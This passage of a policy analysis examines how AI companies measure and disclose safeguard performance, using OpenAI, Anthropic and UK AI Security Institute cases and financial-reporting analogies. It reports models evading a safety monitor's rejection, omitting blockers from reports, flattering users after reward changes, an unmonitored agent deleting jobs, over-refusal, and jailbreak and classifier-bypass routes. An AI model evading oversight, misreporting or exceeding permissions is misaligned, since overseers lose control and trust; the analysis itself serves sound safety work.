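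OpenAI gives a similar warning about GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the same family. Luna resisted jailbreaks much better than earlier models, but OpenAI noted that some of its higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### Rare events and chance

Serious misuse is rare, so even a large company may have few cases to calculate a rate from. If reviewers read 100,000 of the million exchanges in the example, they should find about 100 harmful attempts. If the safeguard caught 90 of them, recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 94%. A fall to 54% would be obvious in the next sample, but a fall to 86% could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88%, reviewers would need about 3,800 harmful attempts in each quarter, and the example has only 1,000. Some gradual declines would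 become visible only over several quarters. A report should therefore give the underlying counts so readers can combine quarters.

OpenAI did publish counts when it compared GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol. It simulated how each model would behave on 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff's work, then flagged behaviour that went against what users wanted. Flags for more serious behaviour fell by 36%, from 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 42 for GPT-6 Sol. If the flags are independent events, the 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from about 6% to 57%. GPT-6 Sol probably behaved better, but it isn't clear by how much.

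Less serious flags also fell, from 19.67% of tasks to 14.80%. But within that total, flags for exfiltration, which means moving data somewhere it shouldn't go, became more common. A report that gave only the total would have hidden this increase, the only one OpenAI found.

### Breaks in a series

A break occurs when a company changes how it produces a figure, so that readers can't compare the values before and after. For example, a harder test makes an unchanged model look worse. A new classifier changes both the safeguard and the measurement if the published figure is the share of traffic it flags. If that share rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, the new classifier may be catching more misuse, raising more false alarms or using a broader definition of harm.

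A series of scores can also break when a company tests a new model under different settings. Current models can spend more or less effort reasoning before they answer. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, to represent the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest. It reported many of the alignment results for GPT-6 Astra at the highest setting. Both choices make sense, but scores from different settings shouldn't appear in the same series.

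The GPT-6 Astra system card shows how quickly a break can occur. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it added results for several models, including GPT-6 Astra, on slightly updated versions of five alignment tests. On one test, which examines what a model does after a second model has rejected an action as unsafe, the score that changed was an older model's.

| Share of trials in which the model tried to get around the rejection | Version of 3 September | Version of 22 September |
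|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No figure in the text | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

A reader who took GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from the first version and GPT-5.6 Luna's from the second would think the two models were almost equal, but on the same version, Sol's rate is 1.7 times Luna's.

OpenAI wrote in the card that scores from earlier system cards should generally not be considered "directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, grading and test data change. Even when it reruns older models for a new card, it may use later versions of them, so the rise from 5% to 7.3% could reflect the new test, a changed model or chance.

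Comparing two models on the same test may not be fair if the test consists of attacks on the older one. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI said low scores were expected for the older models because other AI models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models.

This effect can be large. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail against 10% of all attacks, and the failures of one are unrelated to those of the other. A tester collects 100 attacks that defeated the old model and tries them on both. The old model stops none of them and the new one stops about 90, although neither is stronger overall. GPT-6 Astra also did better against attackers that adapt during a conversation, so its improvement is probably real, but the gap between 5.8% and 97.3% exaggerates it. A fairer test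 would also include attacks developed against the new model.

### How to repair a break

When a company changes its method, the best way to keep its figures comparable is to run the old and new methods together for at least one period, then recast the earlier figures under the new method, as companies do when they reorganise their business segments. For example, a company that replaces its test with a harder one might run both in the third quarter.

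| Quarter | Failures on the old test | Failures on the new test | Recast series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | | 12.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | | 12% | 12% |

The overlap shows that failures fell by a fifth in the last quarter. Without it, the company would have published 4%, 5%, 6% and 12%, and failures would have appeared to double that quarter.

The recast figures for the first two quarters are the old ones multiplied by 2.5, the ratio between the two tests in the third quarter. They are estimates, because the ratio may have been different earlier. If the first quarter's model was especially weak against a type of attack that only the new test includes, its failure rate on that test would have been higher than 10%. Running the earlier model and its safeguards on the new test is better, but it requires the company to keep working copies of both.

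SecureBio provides a real example of an overlap, though for a test of what models can do. It has a test of practical virology knowledge and a newer version that is harder to pass with shortcuts. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both, roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Since the scores and the gain were nearly the same on both versions, readers can compare results across them with some confidence, at least for these models.

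Figures from live use are harder to recast, because the company needs to have kept the old traffic, and OpenAI has promised some customers that it won't retain their data. For those customers, the company would need to run both classifiers on live traffic and record only the totals, which it has to plan before it retires the old classifier.

Errors also accumulate with each repair. If the conversion from each overlap could be wrong by about 10%, and the errors are independent, a series with five breaks could be wrong by about 22% (10% × √5). A company can limit this by keeping one old model and its safeguards unchanged and running them on every new test, which would link each new result directly to the same starting point.

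### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

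This kind of report is useful because OpenAI named what had got worse as well as what had improved. The comparison also shows why it matters which users a safeguard covers. The extra instructions help people who use Codex, but a business that builds its own product on the same model wouldn't get them automatically. A single omission rate for the model would be too high for Codex users or too low for everyone else.

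OpenAI's new system card includes a test called Blocker Deception. The deception section of the older GPT-6 Astra card had only two tests, one on misleading reports about coding and one on a missing search tool. That section has no Blocker Deception score, so readers can compare the two models on this test only if OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra on it.

OpenAI also found that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz approved of the plain admission and wrote that the adjustment partly mitigated the problem. To judge the adjustment, readers would need the success rate of jailbreaks and the refusal rate for harmless requests, both before and after the change. If fewer jailbreaks succeeded but the models also refused more harmless requests, OpenAI might have made the models more cautious without making them any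 better at recognising an attack.

A report has to define what counts as a failure before readers can compare rates. SecureBio found a lapse in refusals in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. With the classifiers off, the variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. In some cases, it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio acknowledged that this reduced the direct risk, but warned that the advice could still work for a dangerous sequence. A tester who counted those answers as safe would have reported a smaller decline.

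OpenAI fixed the lapse before release, so a report comparing only released versions would have shown 100% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If a similar weakness appeared in a model already in use, a comparison made only at each release could miss it.

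## Which measures would have shown known changes in safeguards?

Four episodes from 2024 to 2026 allow a rough check of both designs. Nobody ran both kinds of measure in any of them, so some of the comparison rests on judgement about what a missing measure would have shown.

### Contractors without a classifier

Anthropic introduced its bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms used by about 50,000 outside contractors, who had about 133 million exchanges with the models. According to The Next Web, many of the vendors that vetted these contractors had no screening that would have stopped someone trying to make a known weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer (someone paid to attack the model).

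The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic noticed the gap. Anthropic closed it the same month an outside tip exposed a separate problem on the same platforms, the key contractors had used to reach other models. One investigation may have led to the other, but that is a guess.

Nobody could have found the gap from the figures Anthropic was publishing. For the second half of 2025, it published counts such as appeals against account bans, which don't depend on where a classifier is running. Anthropic also published its first risk report while the gap was open, and rated the risk as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It has since changed that rating to low.

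Managers tracking weekly flags would not have seen a drop, because the classifiers had never run on this traffic. The only visible change would have come in April 2026, when the repair began adding contractors' flags to the total. Anthropic's later review flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about 109 a month. If the classifiers had flagged the same transcripts, the repair would have raised the monthly total by about that many, which would have looked like a rise in misuse.

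A coverage figure would have shown the gap if Anthropic had counted all traffic independently of the classifier's logs and broken the figure down by platform. If contractors produced 1% of all exchanges, for example, overall coverage would have been 99% even though coverage on the contractor platforms was zero.

Anthropic now publishes this kind of breakdown for another safeguard, the monitors that check how its staff's AI agents behave. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a monitor checks 25% of potentially impactful actions from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use. If a monitor checks a random 0.2% of exchanges, it has about an 18% chance of checking at least one exchange from an incident spread over 100.

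Anthropic's monitoring does not cover all internal use. In one case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

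An outside test through an ordinary customer account would almost certainly have missed the contractor gap, because the classifiers were running on those accounts the whole time. To find the gap, testers would have needed an account on every platform where outsiders use the models. Anthropic would have had to supply the list of platforms, and its February report suggests that it would have omitted the one the contractors used. METR's reviews of the August report dealt with other risks, such as the misaligned models that Jurkovic and colleagues examined.

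A commentary in Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that if someone claimed to have bypassed Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak that got through them. Tests that use only jailbreaks would not detect such a route.

Neither design would easily catch misuse disguised as assigned work. In the later review, staff found no clearly concerning misuse in a random 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from authorised attacks. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random 30 would still have included none of them about 5% of the time. The review therefore makes widespread misuse in this group unlikely, but can't rule out a few cases. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

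### An update that users liked

Anthropic had no figure for its contractor platforms. OpenAI had many figures for an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, and most were encouraging.

The update made the model flatter users and made it more likely to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains a model partly by rewarding it for good answers, and it combines several signals to decide which answers are good. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its main reward signal. That signal had limited flattery, so it had in effect been a safeguard.

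| Check before launch | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by its own experts | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None was part of the launch process |

OpenAI relied on the figures over its testers' doubts and launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see clearly from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

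If a rule had required OpenAI to publish the figures its managers used, readers would have seen an update that users preferred. This case is harder for supporters of internal metrics than ADM's, because the figures were accurate and OpenAI used them to make the decision, but they did not measure what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first statement, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up, and may not discover the mistake for months.

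A list of OpenAI's launch checks would have been more useful to readers than the results of those checks. OpenAI had researchers working on problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the launch process. With the list, readers could have seen that good results didn't rule out flattery.

A standardized test for flattery would probably have caught the change, since it was large enough for OpenAI to recognise within days of launch. But someone would have had to think of requiring that test beforehand. A common test such as AILuminate counts harmful answers to hazardous requests, so it would not count praise for a user's foolish business idea. OpenAI's own safety tests had a similar limitation, because the ones that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users.

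The test would also have had to run at the right time. OpenAI didn't announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it published system cards only for big launches. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. California requires transparency reports only for new or substantially modified models, and a similar rule for test scores might not have applied to any of these updates.

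Before launch, the best warning was the expert testers' impression, which neither kind of disclosure would have expressed as a number. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such impressions, even when its metrics look good, and to add tests for flattery. STREAM already asks companies to report notable disagreements about what their results mean. A similar reporting requirement for launches could have revealed that some testers had doubts.

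### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI said it had learned over time that ChatGPT's safeguards are most reliable in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

With a weakness like this, protection can get worse even if the company changes nothing. If conversations get longer, more of them will reach the point where the safeguard is unreliable. The table shows why a single average is a poor way to detect this. In the first row, 95% of risky messages come early in a conversation and 5% come late.

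| | Late messages, as a share of risky messages | Failures early in a conversation | Failures late in a conversation | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.2% |
| An update weakens the safeguard in long conversations | 5% | 1% | 15% | 1.7% |
| People have longer conversations | 20% | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |

The overall rate rises by about the same small amount in both cases. Separate rates for early and late messages would show that the late failure rate had tripled in one case and stayed the same in the other. A company could produce these rates from its own traffic if it reviewed enough long conversations. A fixed outside test that included long conversations could detect the weaker safeguard, but it would not detect the change in how people use the product.

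OpenAI published figures two months later, in its post on sensitive conversations. Besides reporting fewer failures on its tests and in live use, it used a new set of difficult examples to estimate that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. This was an improvement on the August statement, which gave no rate for long conversations. But a single score from a new test can't show how much the safeguard had improved since August.

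The 95% is also hard to translate into risk for a user. If it refers to single answers and failures are independent, someone who sends ten risky messages has about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer. If it refers to whole conversations, the chance is at most 5%. A standardized measure would have to specify whether it counts answers or conversations.

AILuminate doesn't test long conversations, which would be difficult to standardize because what a user says next depends on what the model has just said. Testers could use a fixed script, but the user would then sometimes respond to things the model never said. They could have another AI model play the user, but then no two models would face exactly the same conversation. A reasonable compromise is to give every model the same long transcript and score only its next answer, although the earlier answers in the transcript would not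 be the model's own.

Both designs would have trouble detecting harm that builds up over weeks, when each answer looks acceptable by itself. OpenAI created its "safety summaries" for such cases, but a reviewer who reads one exchange at a time would lack the context they provide.

### How long experts need to break a safeguard

The clearest example of safeguards getting stronger comes from measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its experts attack leading models and record how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart.

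| | First system | System released six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed for biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| What the experts used | A weakness that was already public | A new universal jailbreak |

The second system took about 40 times as long to break. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The institute did not name the systems, so they may come from different companies, though the announcement's wording could suggest that one company's new model was 40 times better protected than its old one. The comparison also rests on one attack time for each system, and that time depends partly on how early the expert happens to try the right idea.

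Progress was much slower elsewhere. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, put the time needed to jailbreak a model at about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems. The institute warned that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and kinds of misuse someone measures. A company that could choose its own figure might publish a 40-fold improvement in biology and leave out the 10-minute figure for other harmful content.

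The improvement came after several companies had added new training methods and classifiers, but companies' own data would probably have shown it less clearly. Counts of blocked attempts also depend on how many people try, and recall in live traffic mostly reflects ordinary attempts. Few people who ask for something dangerous have an expert's skill and seven hours to spend on it, so a sample of traffic may contain no attacks like the institute's.

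The closest internal equivalent is the time a company's own testers need to find a weakness, which could easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Don't Worry About the Vase concluded from Anthropic's August report that the British institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If a company's testers needed 30 hours to find a weakness that the institute could find in 7, the company's figure would be accurate but too reassuring.

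A fixed set of attacks would have detected the improvement, but systems would soon have reached the maximum score. Once a company fixes a public weakness, the old attack fails every time, so a test of such attacks would give a perfect score to a system that experts can still break in a working day. The institute keeps the goal the same and lets its experts change their methods. This makes the result harder for others to repeat, but the measure stays useful for longer. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so it can still report how long each one took to find.

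Readers also could not have inferred the improvement from tests of what models can do. The institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The strength of a safeguard seems to depend mainly on how much work the company puts into it.

Expert time can change even when the safeguard doesn't, because it also depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Suppose a tool like this cut the time needed to jailbreak an unchanged system from 7 hours to 1. Customers would be less protected against attackers who had the tool, even though the company had not loosened its safeguard. Testers could tell whether the tool or a looser safeguard caused a drop by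 also using the tool on an older system. If the older system's time also fell to a seventh of what it was, the tool would explain the whole drop.

The time experts need to get past safeguards does not indicate how often real attackers succeed, even when the tools are the same. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also cautions that whether a model answers may not indicate the real danger, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

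### The four cases side by side

In this table, "judgement" marks a conclusion about a measure that nobody is known to have run at the time. The other entries describe either recorded results or limits that follow directly from how a test works.

| Change | Internal management metrics | Standardized measures |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor chats without bioweapon classifiers, May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic had no figure that revealed the gap. Coverage by platform would have revealed it (judgement). | A test through customer accounts would have missed it (judgement). |
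| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's automated tests and user trial looked good. | A flattery test on every update would probably have caught it, but a test of hazardous requests would not (judgement). |
| Weaker safeguards in long conversations, acknowledged August 2025 | Failure rates by conversation length would have shown it, but an overall average would have hidden most of it (judgement). | Tests with one prompt and one answer can't detect it. A test with long conversations could have (judgement). |
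| Stronger protection against biological misuse, 2024 to 2025 | Counts of blocked attempts would not have shown it reliably (judgement). | Expert time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two unnamed systems. A fixed set of old attacks would soon have become saturated (judgement). |

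## Can one rule require both kinds of measure?

Neither kind of measure alone would have shown all four of these changes. Financial regulators have a similar problem with company accounts, and some of their rules require companies to publish their own figure together with a standard one.

### How Regulation G pairs the figures

The SEC's *Regulation G* requires a company that publishes a non-GAAP figure, such as adjusted earnings, to also publish the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation of the two. Congress told the SEC to write the rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a series of corporate scandals, and it took effect in March 2003. For example, many companies report EBITDA, their earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The law firm Cooley (2025) explains that they have to reconcile it to net income rather than operating income, so the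 reconciliation must show interest and tax as well.

According to SEC staff guidance in *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), some measures are so misleading that even detailed disclosure of every adjustment would not cure them. A company risks producing such a measure if it leaves out the normal cash costs of running its business, or removes one-off losses but keeps one-off gains from the same period. If it changes a measure significantly, it may have to recast its figures for earlier periods.

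Some of the related rules depend heavily on wording. In its filings, a company can't remove a cost as "non-recurring" if it had a similar one in the past two years or will probably have another in the next two. But the staff allow it to remove the same cost under a different description. Under a similar rule, an AI company could leave awkward cases out of its failure rate as long as it avoided the forbidden label.

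### What changed after 2003

Early studies found that fewer companies published adjusted earnings after the new rules, and that those that did excluded less. The drop in the number of companies publishing them was temporary. In *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?*, Black, Christensen and colleagues looked at whether the adjusted figures became less aggressive. They collected 8,136 quarterly results from press releases between 1998 and 2006 and checked how often managers excluded a recurring cost that analysts had left in.

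Managers did this in 21.3% of results before the Act and 17.1% after it. They used such exclusions to turn a missed forecast into a met one in 4.9% of results before and 4.3% after, a difference that could be due to chance. After the Act, they also excluded depreciation and amortization less often and stock-based compensation more often.

Changes in accounting rules explain part of this shift. Companies stopped amortizing goodwill at about the same time, and from 2005 they had to record share-based pay as an expense, which gave them another expense to exclude. But even before the 2005 change, managers had become more likely to exclude share-based pay when analysts did not. The study also had no comparison group of unaffected companies, and the economy was much stronger in the later years. Regulation G probably reduced the most aggressive exclusions a little, while companies that wanted to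 make their results look better found other ways.

The new rules also made enforcement easier. Before the Act, the SEC had to prove that a company intended to mislead investors. Afterwards, it only had to show that the company had broken the disclosure rules. A regulator of AI companies would similarly find it much easier to show that a required table was missing than that a company meant to deceive.

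### Letters from the SEC

The SEC reviews each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If its staff have concerns, they send a comment letter asking the company to explain or correct something, and the SEC later publishes the correspondence. Audit Analytics (2016) found that 207 of the 479 companies with letters in four months of 2016 had received at least one comment about non-GAAP figures.

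These letters seem to make companies' own figures more comparable. In *The Effect of SEC’s Comment Letters on the Comparability of Non-GAAP Earnings*, Yen, Lo and colleagues (2024) studied 342 companies for up to four years before and after their first such letter. To compare adjusted earnings, they used De Franco's measure of how differently two companies' accounts would report the same events.

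| Compared with | Average gap, as a share of market value | Estimated change after a letter |
|---|---|---|
| The typical company in the same industry | 1.53% | 0.32 percentage points smaller |
| The four most comparable companies in the industry | 1.12% | 0.08 percentage points smaller |

Analysts' forecasts also became more accurate and closer together. Comparability improved more at these companies than at similar ones that had received no letter, though only by 0.11 to 0.13 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but modest. Yen and colleagues also found lower comparability after 2010, when SEC staff began to let companies exclude recurring costs as long as they explained why. Other things changed in those years too, but the result suggests that requiring companies to explain their exclusions is a poor substitute for limiting what they may exclude.

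In comment letters, SEC staff object to full income statements made of adjusted figures, because they think this format gives those figures too much prominence. But Gomez, Heflin and Wang (2023) found that when companies dropped these statements at the SEC's direction, their earnings announcements became less informative and analysts' forecasts less accurate. Readers had apparently been using the statements to see which lines the adjustments affected. Jo and Yang (2020), in *SEC Comment Letters on Firms’ Use of Non-GAAP Measures*, found that companies that received comments were more likely than other reviewed companies to drop their own measures, and that those that kept them justified them more fully. A regulator that questions AI companies' safety figures should therefore concentrate on definitions and omissions, and be cautious about banning a format that readers find useful.

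### Company measures inside the accounts from 2027

A new international accounting standard, IFRS 18, will bring many companies' own measures into their financial statements. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies must also restate the previous year's figures. ESMA's *Reshaping performance* (2026), a statement by the EU's securities regulator, explains the requirements.

IFRS 18 strengthens both the standard figures and the rules for companies' own measures. Every company will have to report operating profit under a common definition. Companies already publish figures they call operating profit, but some include their share of profits from businesses they partly own, which IFRS 18 classes as investing income.

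The new rules on companies' own figures apply to what IFRS 18 calls management-defined performance measures. These are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public, outside its accounts, to present its managers' view of how the whole company is doing. For each one, a note in the accounts must include:

- the reason managers think it is useful
- the method of calculation
- a reconciliation to the closest standard figure, with the tax effect of each item
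- a warning that other companies' measures with similar names may not be comparable

A company that changes, adds or drops a measure must explain the change, give its reasons and restate earlier figures unless that is impracticable, according to IFRS Community's *Presentation and Disclosure of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)*. Auditors will check the note because it is part of the financial statements, whereas they don't normally check the adjusted earnings in an American press release.

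IFRS 18 is a good model for AI safety figures, but it starts from what a company says in public. An AI rule should also cover what managers see internally, as the segment rules do. A company would then have to define a refusal rate it advertised in a blog post and disclose a recall rate that its managers followed but had never published.

IFRS 18 also covers only income and expenses, so it would not have applied when Twitter changed how it counted users. Winston & Strawn (2024), a law firm, notes that the SEC's definition of a non-GAAP measure similarly excludes customer numbers and other operating metrics, and recommends that companies define them anyway. Nearly all safety figures are non-financial, so an AI rule would have to require companies to define them.

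### A limit on banks' own models

Bank regulation goes beyond disclosure and limits how far a company's own figure can differ from the standard one. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, and riskier loans require more of it. Since the 2000s, regulators have let many large banks estimate this risk with their own models instead of a standard formula.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, examines how German banks used this freedom. Banks systematically understated the risk of their loans, and those with more to gain understated it more. They also charged higher interest on loans whose capital requirements came from their own models, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they reported.

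In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on a floor for banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital they need. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's total can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's own models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, it would need $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion.

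A floor makes sense for banks because both calculations estimate the same thing. An AI company's recall on live traffic and its score on a fixed set of attacks measure different things, so a floor linking them would be meaningless. A regulator could set a floor where the company and an outside tester measure the same quantity, such as the share of expert attacks that succeed. If outside experts succeeded in 20% of attempts and the company's own testers in 2%, the banks' percentage floor would require the company to assume a success rate of at least 14.5% in its risk assessment.

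### A specimen disclosure for one safeguard

The table below uses an invented company and invented figures to show how a quarterly disclosure could combine these ideas. The safeguard is a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. An outside body defines the first three measures, and the company defines the other two.

| Measure | Last quarter, as published | Last quarter, recast | This quarter |
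|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: exchanges the classifier checked | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Standard: test attacks blocked | 812 of 1,000 | 812 of 1,000 | 760 of 1,000 |
| Standard: harmless test requests blocked | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 18 of 1,000 |
| Company: harmful attempts caught in reviewed traffic | 242 of 260 (93%) | 228 of 240 (95%) | 240 of 250 (96%) |
| Company: median time to fix a reported bypass | 6 days | 6 days | 4 days |

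The company's own published figure for the safeguard rose from 93% to 96% partly because this quarter the company stopped counting requests for information found in any textbook. Last quarter there were 20 of these, and the classifier caught 14. Without them, last quarter's figure would have been 95%, and a rise from 95% to 96% in samples of this size could easily be chance. Someone who saw only the company's published figures would not know this and would think the safeguard had improved.

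The standard measures show that protection has weakened. The company launched a product without the classifier, so coverage fell from 99% to 95%. The outside testers spread their attacks over all products in proportion to traffic, and 52 more attacks got through than last quarter. Lower coverage accounts for about 33 of these. The other 19 could be due to chance or a slightly weaker classifier.

In notes below the table, the company would define each of its own metrics and explain why managers use it. For the live figure, it might explain that reviewers read a random sample of exchanges on products where the classifier runs, and that an attempt counts as harmful if two reviewers agree that an answer would give real help with a weapon. It would also describe the change in definition.

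The company would then have to explain why its own figure is 96% when the outside test gives 76%. It can do this by changing one thing at a time and measuring again.

| Change | Share caught or blocked | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own figure | 96% | |
| Use the standard definition of a harmful attempt | 92% | −4 |
| Include the product without the classifier | 87.4% | −4.6 |
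| Replace live attempts with the standard attacks | 76% | −11.4 |

The third row assumes that misuse is as common on the unprotected product as elsewhere, so the figure is 95% of 92%. In the last row, the classifier blocks 80% of the standard attacks where it runs, so the figure is 95% of 80%, or 76%. More than half of the gap is therefore due to the test attacks being harder to stop than what people usually try. The order matters slightly, because the unprotected product would account for 4 points instead of 4.6 if it were included last. The rule should fix the order so that companies can't choose the one that makes them look best.

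An auditor's statement would complete the disclosure. In it, the auditor might report having counted total traffic from server records, reread 500 randomly chosen exchanges and compared the published figures with managers' weekly reports. The auditor would also state what the company had left out of the public version and whether those omissions affected the audit's conclusions.

### What could stand in for a total

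A table explaining the gap protects readers less than a profit reconciliation does, because safety figures don't have to add up to a company total. A company could overlook a whole category of misuse and every figure in the specimen would still look consistent.

Traffic is the closest thing to a usable total, because it divides into three shares that have to add up to 100%: traffic a safeguard can block, traffic it can only flag, and traffic it doesn't cover. If the company switches a classifier off, it has to report the affected traffic in another category. An auditor can check the total against records the safety team doesn't control, such as how much computing the models used. Customers' bills would be less reliable, because staff and contractors may use the models without paying.

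Traffic doesn't show how many harmful attempts there were, but an auditor could create a known number by planting some. Suppose the auditor sends 200 harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the safety team. The classifier blocks 150, staff later close the accounts behind another 20, and the remaining 30 go unnoticed. Unlike a test that the company has agreed to let through, this one also covers account enforcement. It is still limited to attacks the auditor can think of, and the company might recognise accounts that behave unlike real customers.

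The number of real attempts can also be estimated by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If a classifier finds *A* harmful attempts in a sample, reviewers working separately find *B*, and *m* appear on both lists, then

estimated total = *A* × *B* / *m*

With 240 attacks found by the classifier, 150 by the reviewers and 120 by both, the estimated total is 300 and the classifier's estimated recall is 80%. The method assumes that the classifier and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. But they will probably miss some of the same well-disguised attacks, so the true total is likely higher and the recall lower. Companies should present the 80% as an optimistic estimate.

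A single score for all kinds of misuse would require someone to decide how many attempted hacks equal one attempted bioweapon, and that decision would determine the score. Publishing a separate disclosure for each major safeguard is better.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

A disclosure detailed enough to be useful to a regulator could also help an attacker. In the specimen, telling the public that coverage is 95% reveals that a gap exists, but naming the unprotected product would tell attackers which product to target. Keeping the name secret forever would also be a mistake, because an overall figure can hide a small platform with no protection. A sensible compromise is for the company to give the regulator the full breakdown immediately and publish it once the gap is closed, or after a fixed period if it isn't.

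| Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|
| The public | Results and sample sizes, definitions, recast figures, the explanation of the gap, the auditor's statement, and details of gaps that are now closed |
| The regulator and the auditor | Coverage of every platform, gaps that are still open, the classifier's threshold, and recall for each method of attack |
| The auditor only, normally on the company's premises | Attacks that still work, users' conversations and raw traffic records |

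Exact traffic figures would show competitors how fast a product was growing, so the public version could report percentages and give the totals only to the auditor. But the company shouldn't be able to withhold a poor result just because a rival might use it in advertising.

Different readers also use different reports. According to Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, system cards mainly serve regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, while investors rely on financial filings. The draft recommends that companies report which metrics they use to track AI risks and which of these inform executives and the board, so it leans towards internal metrics. It advises companies to disclose only material information, meaning information that could reasonably influence the decisions of a report's main readers.

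That advice works well for keeping annual reports short, but it is risky for safeguards. A company could honestly decide that a platform with 1% of its traffic is immaterial, even if an attacker could use it to get help with a weapon. So the standard measures should apply to every platform, however small.

### Who checks the figures

The public can rely on a partly confidential disclosure only if someone independent has seen the rest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't justify trust in AI companies, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They propose independent audits with secure access to non-public information. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and everyone else would get a summarised or redacted version. Some of the paper's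 contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the proposal, but financial auditing already works in a similar way.

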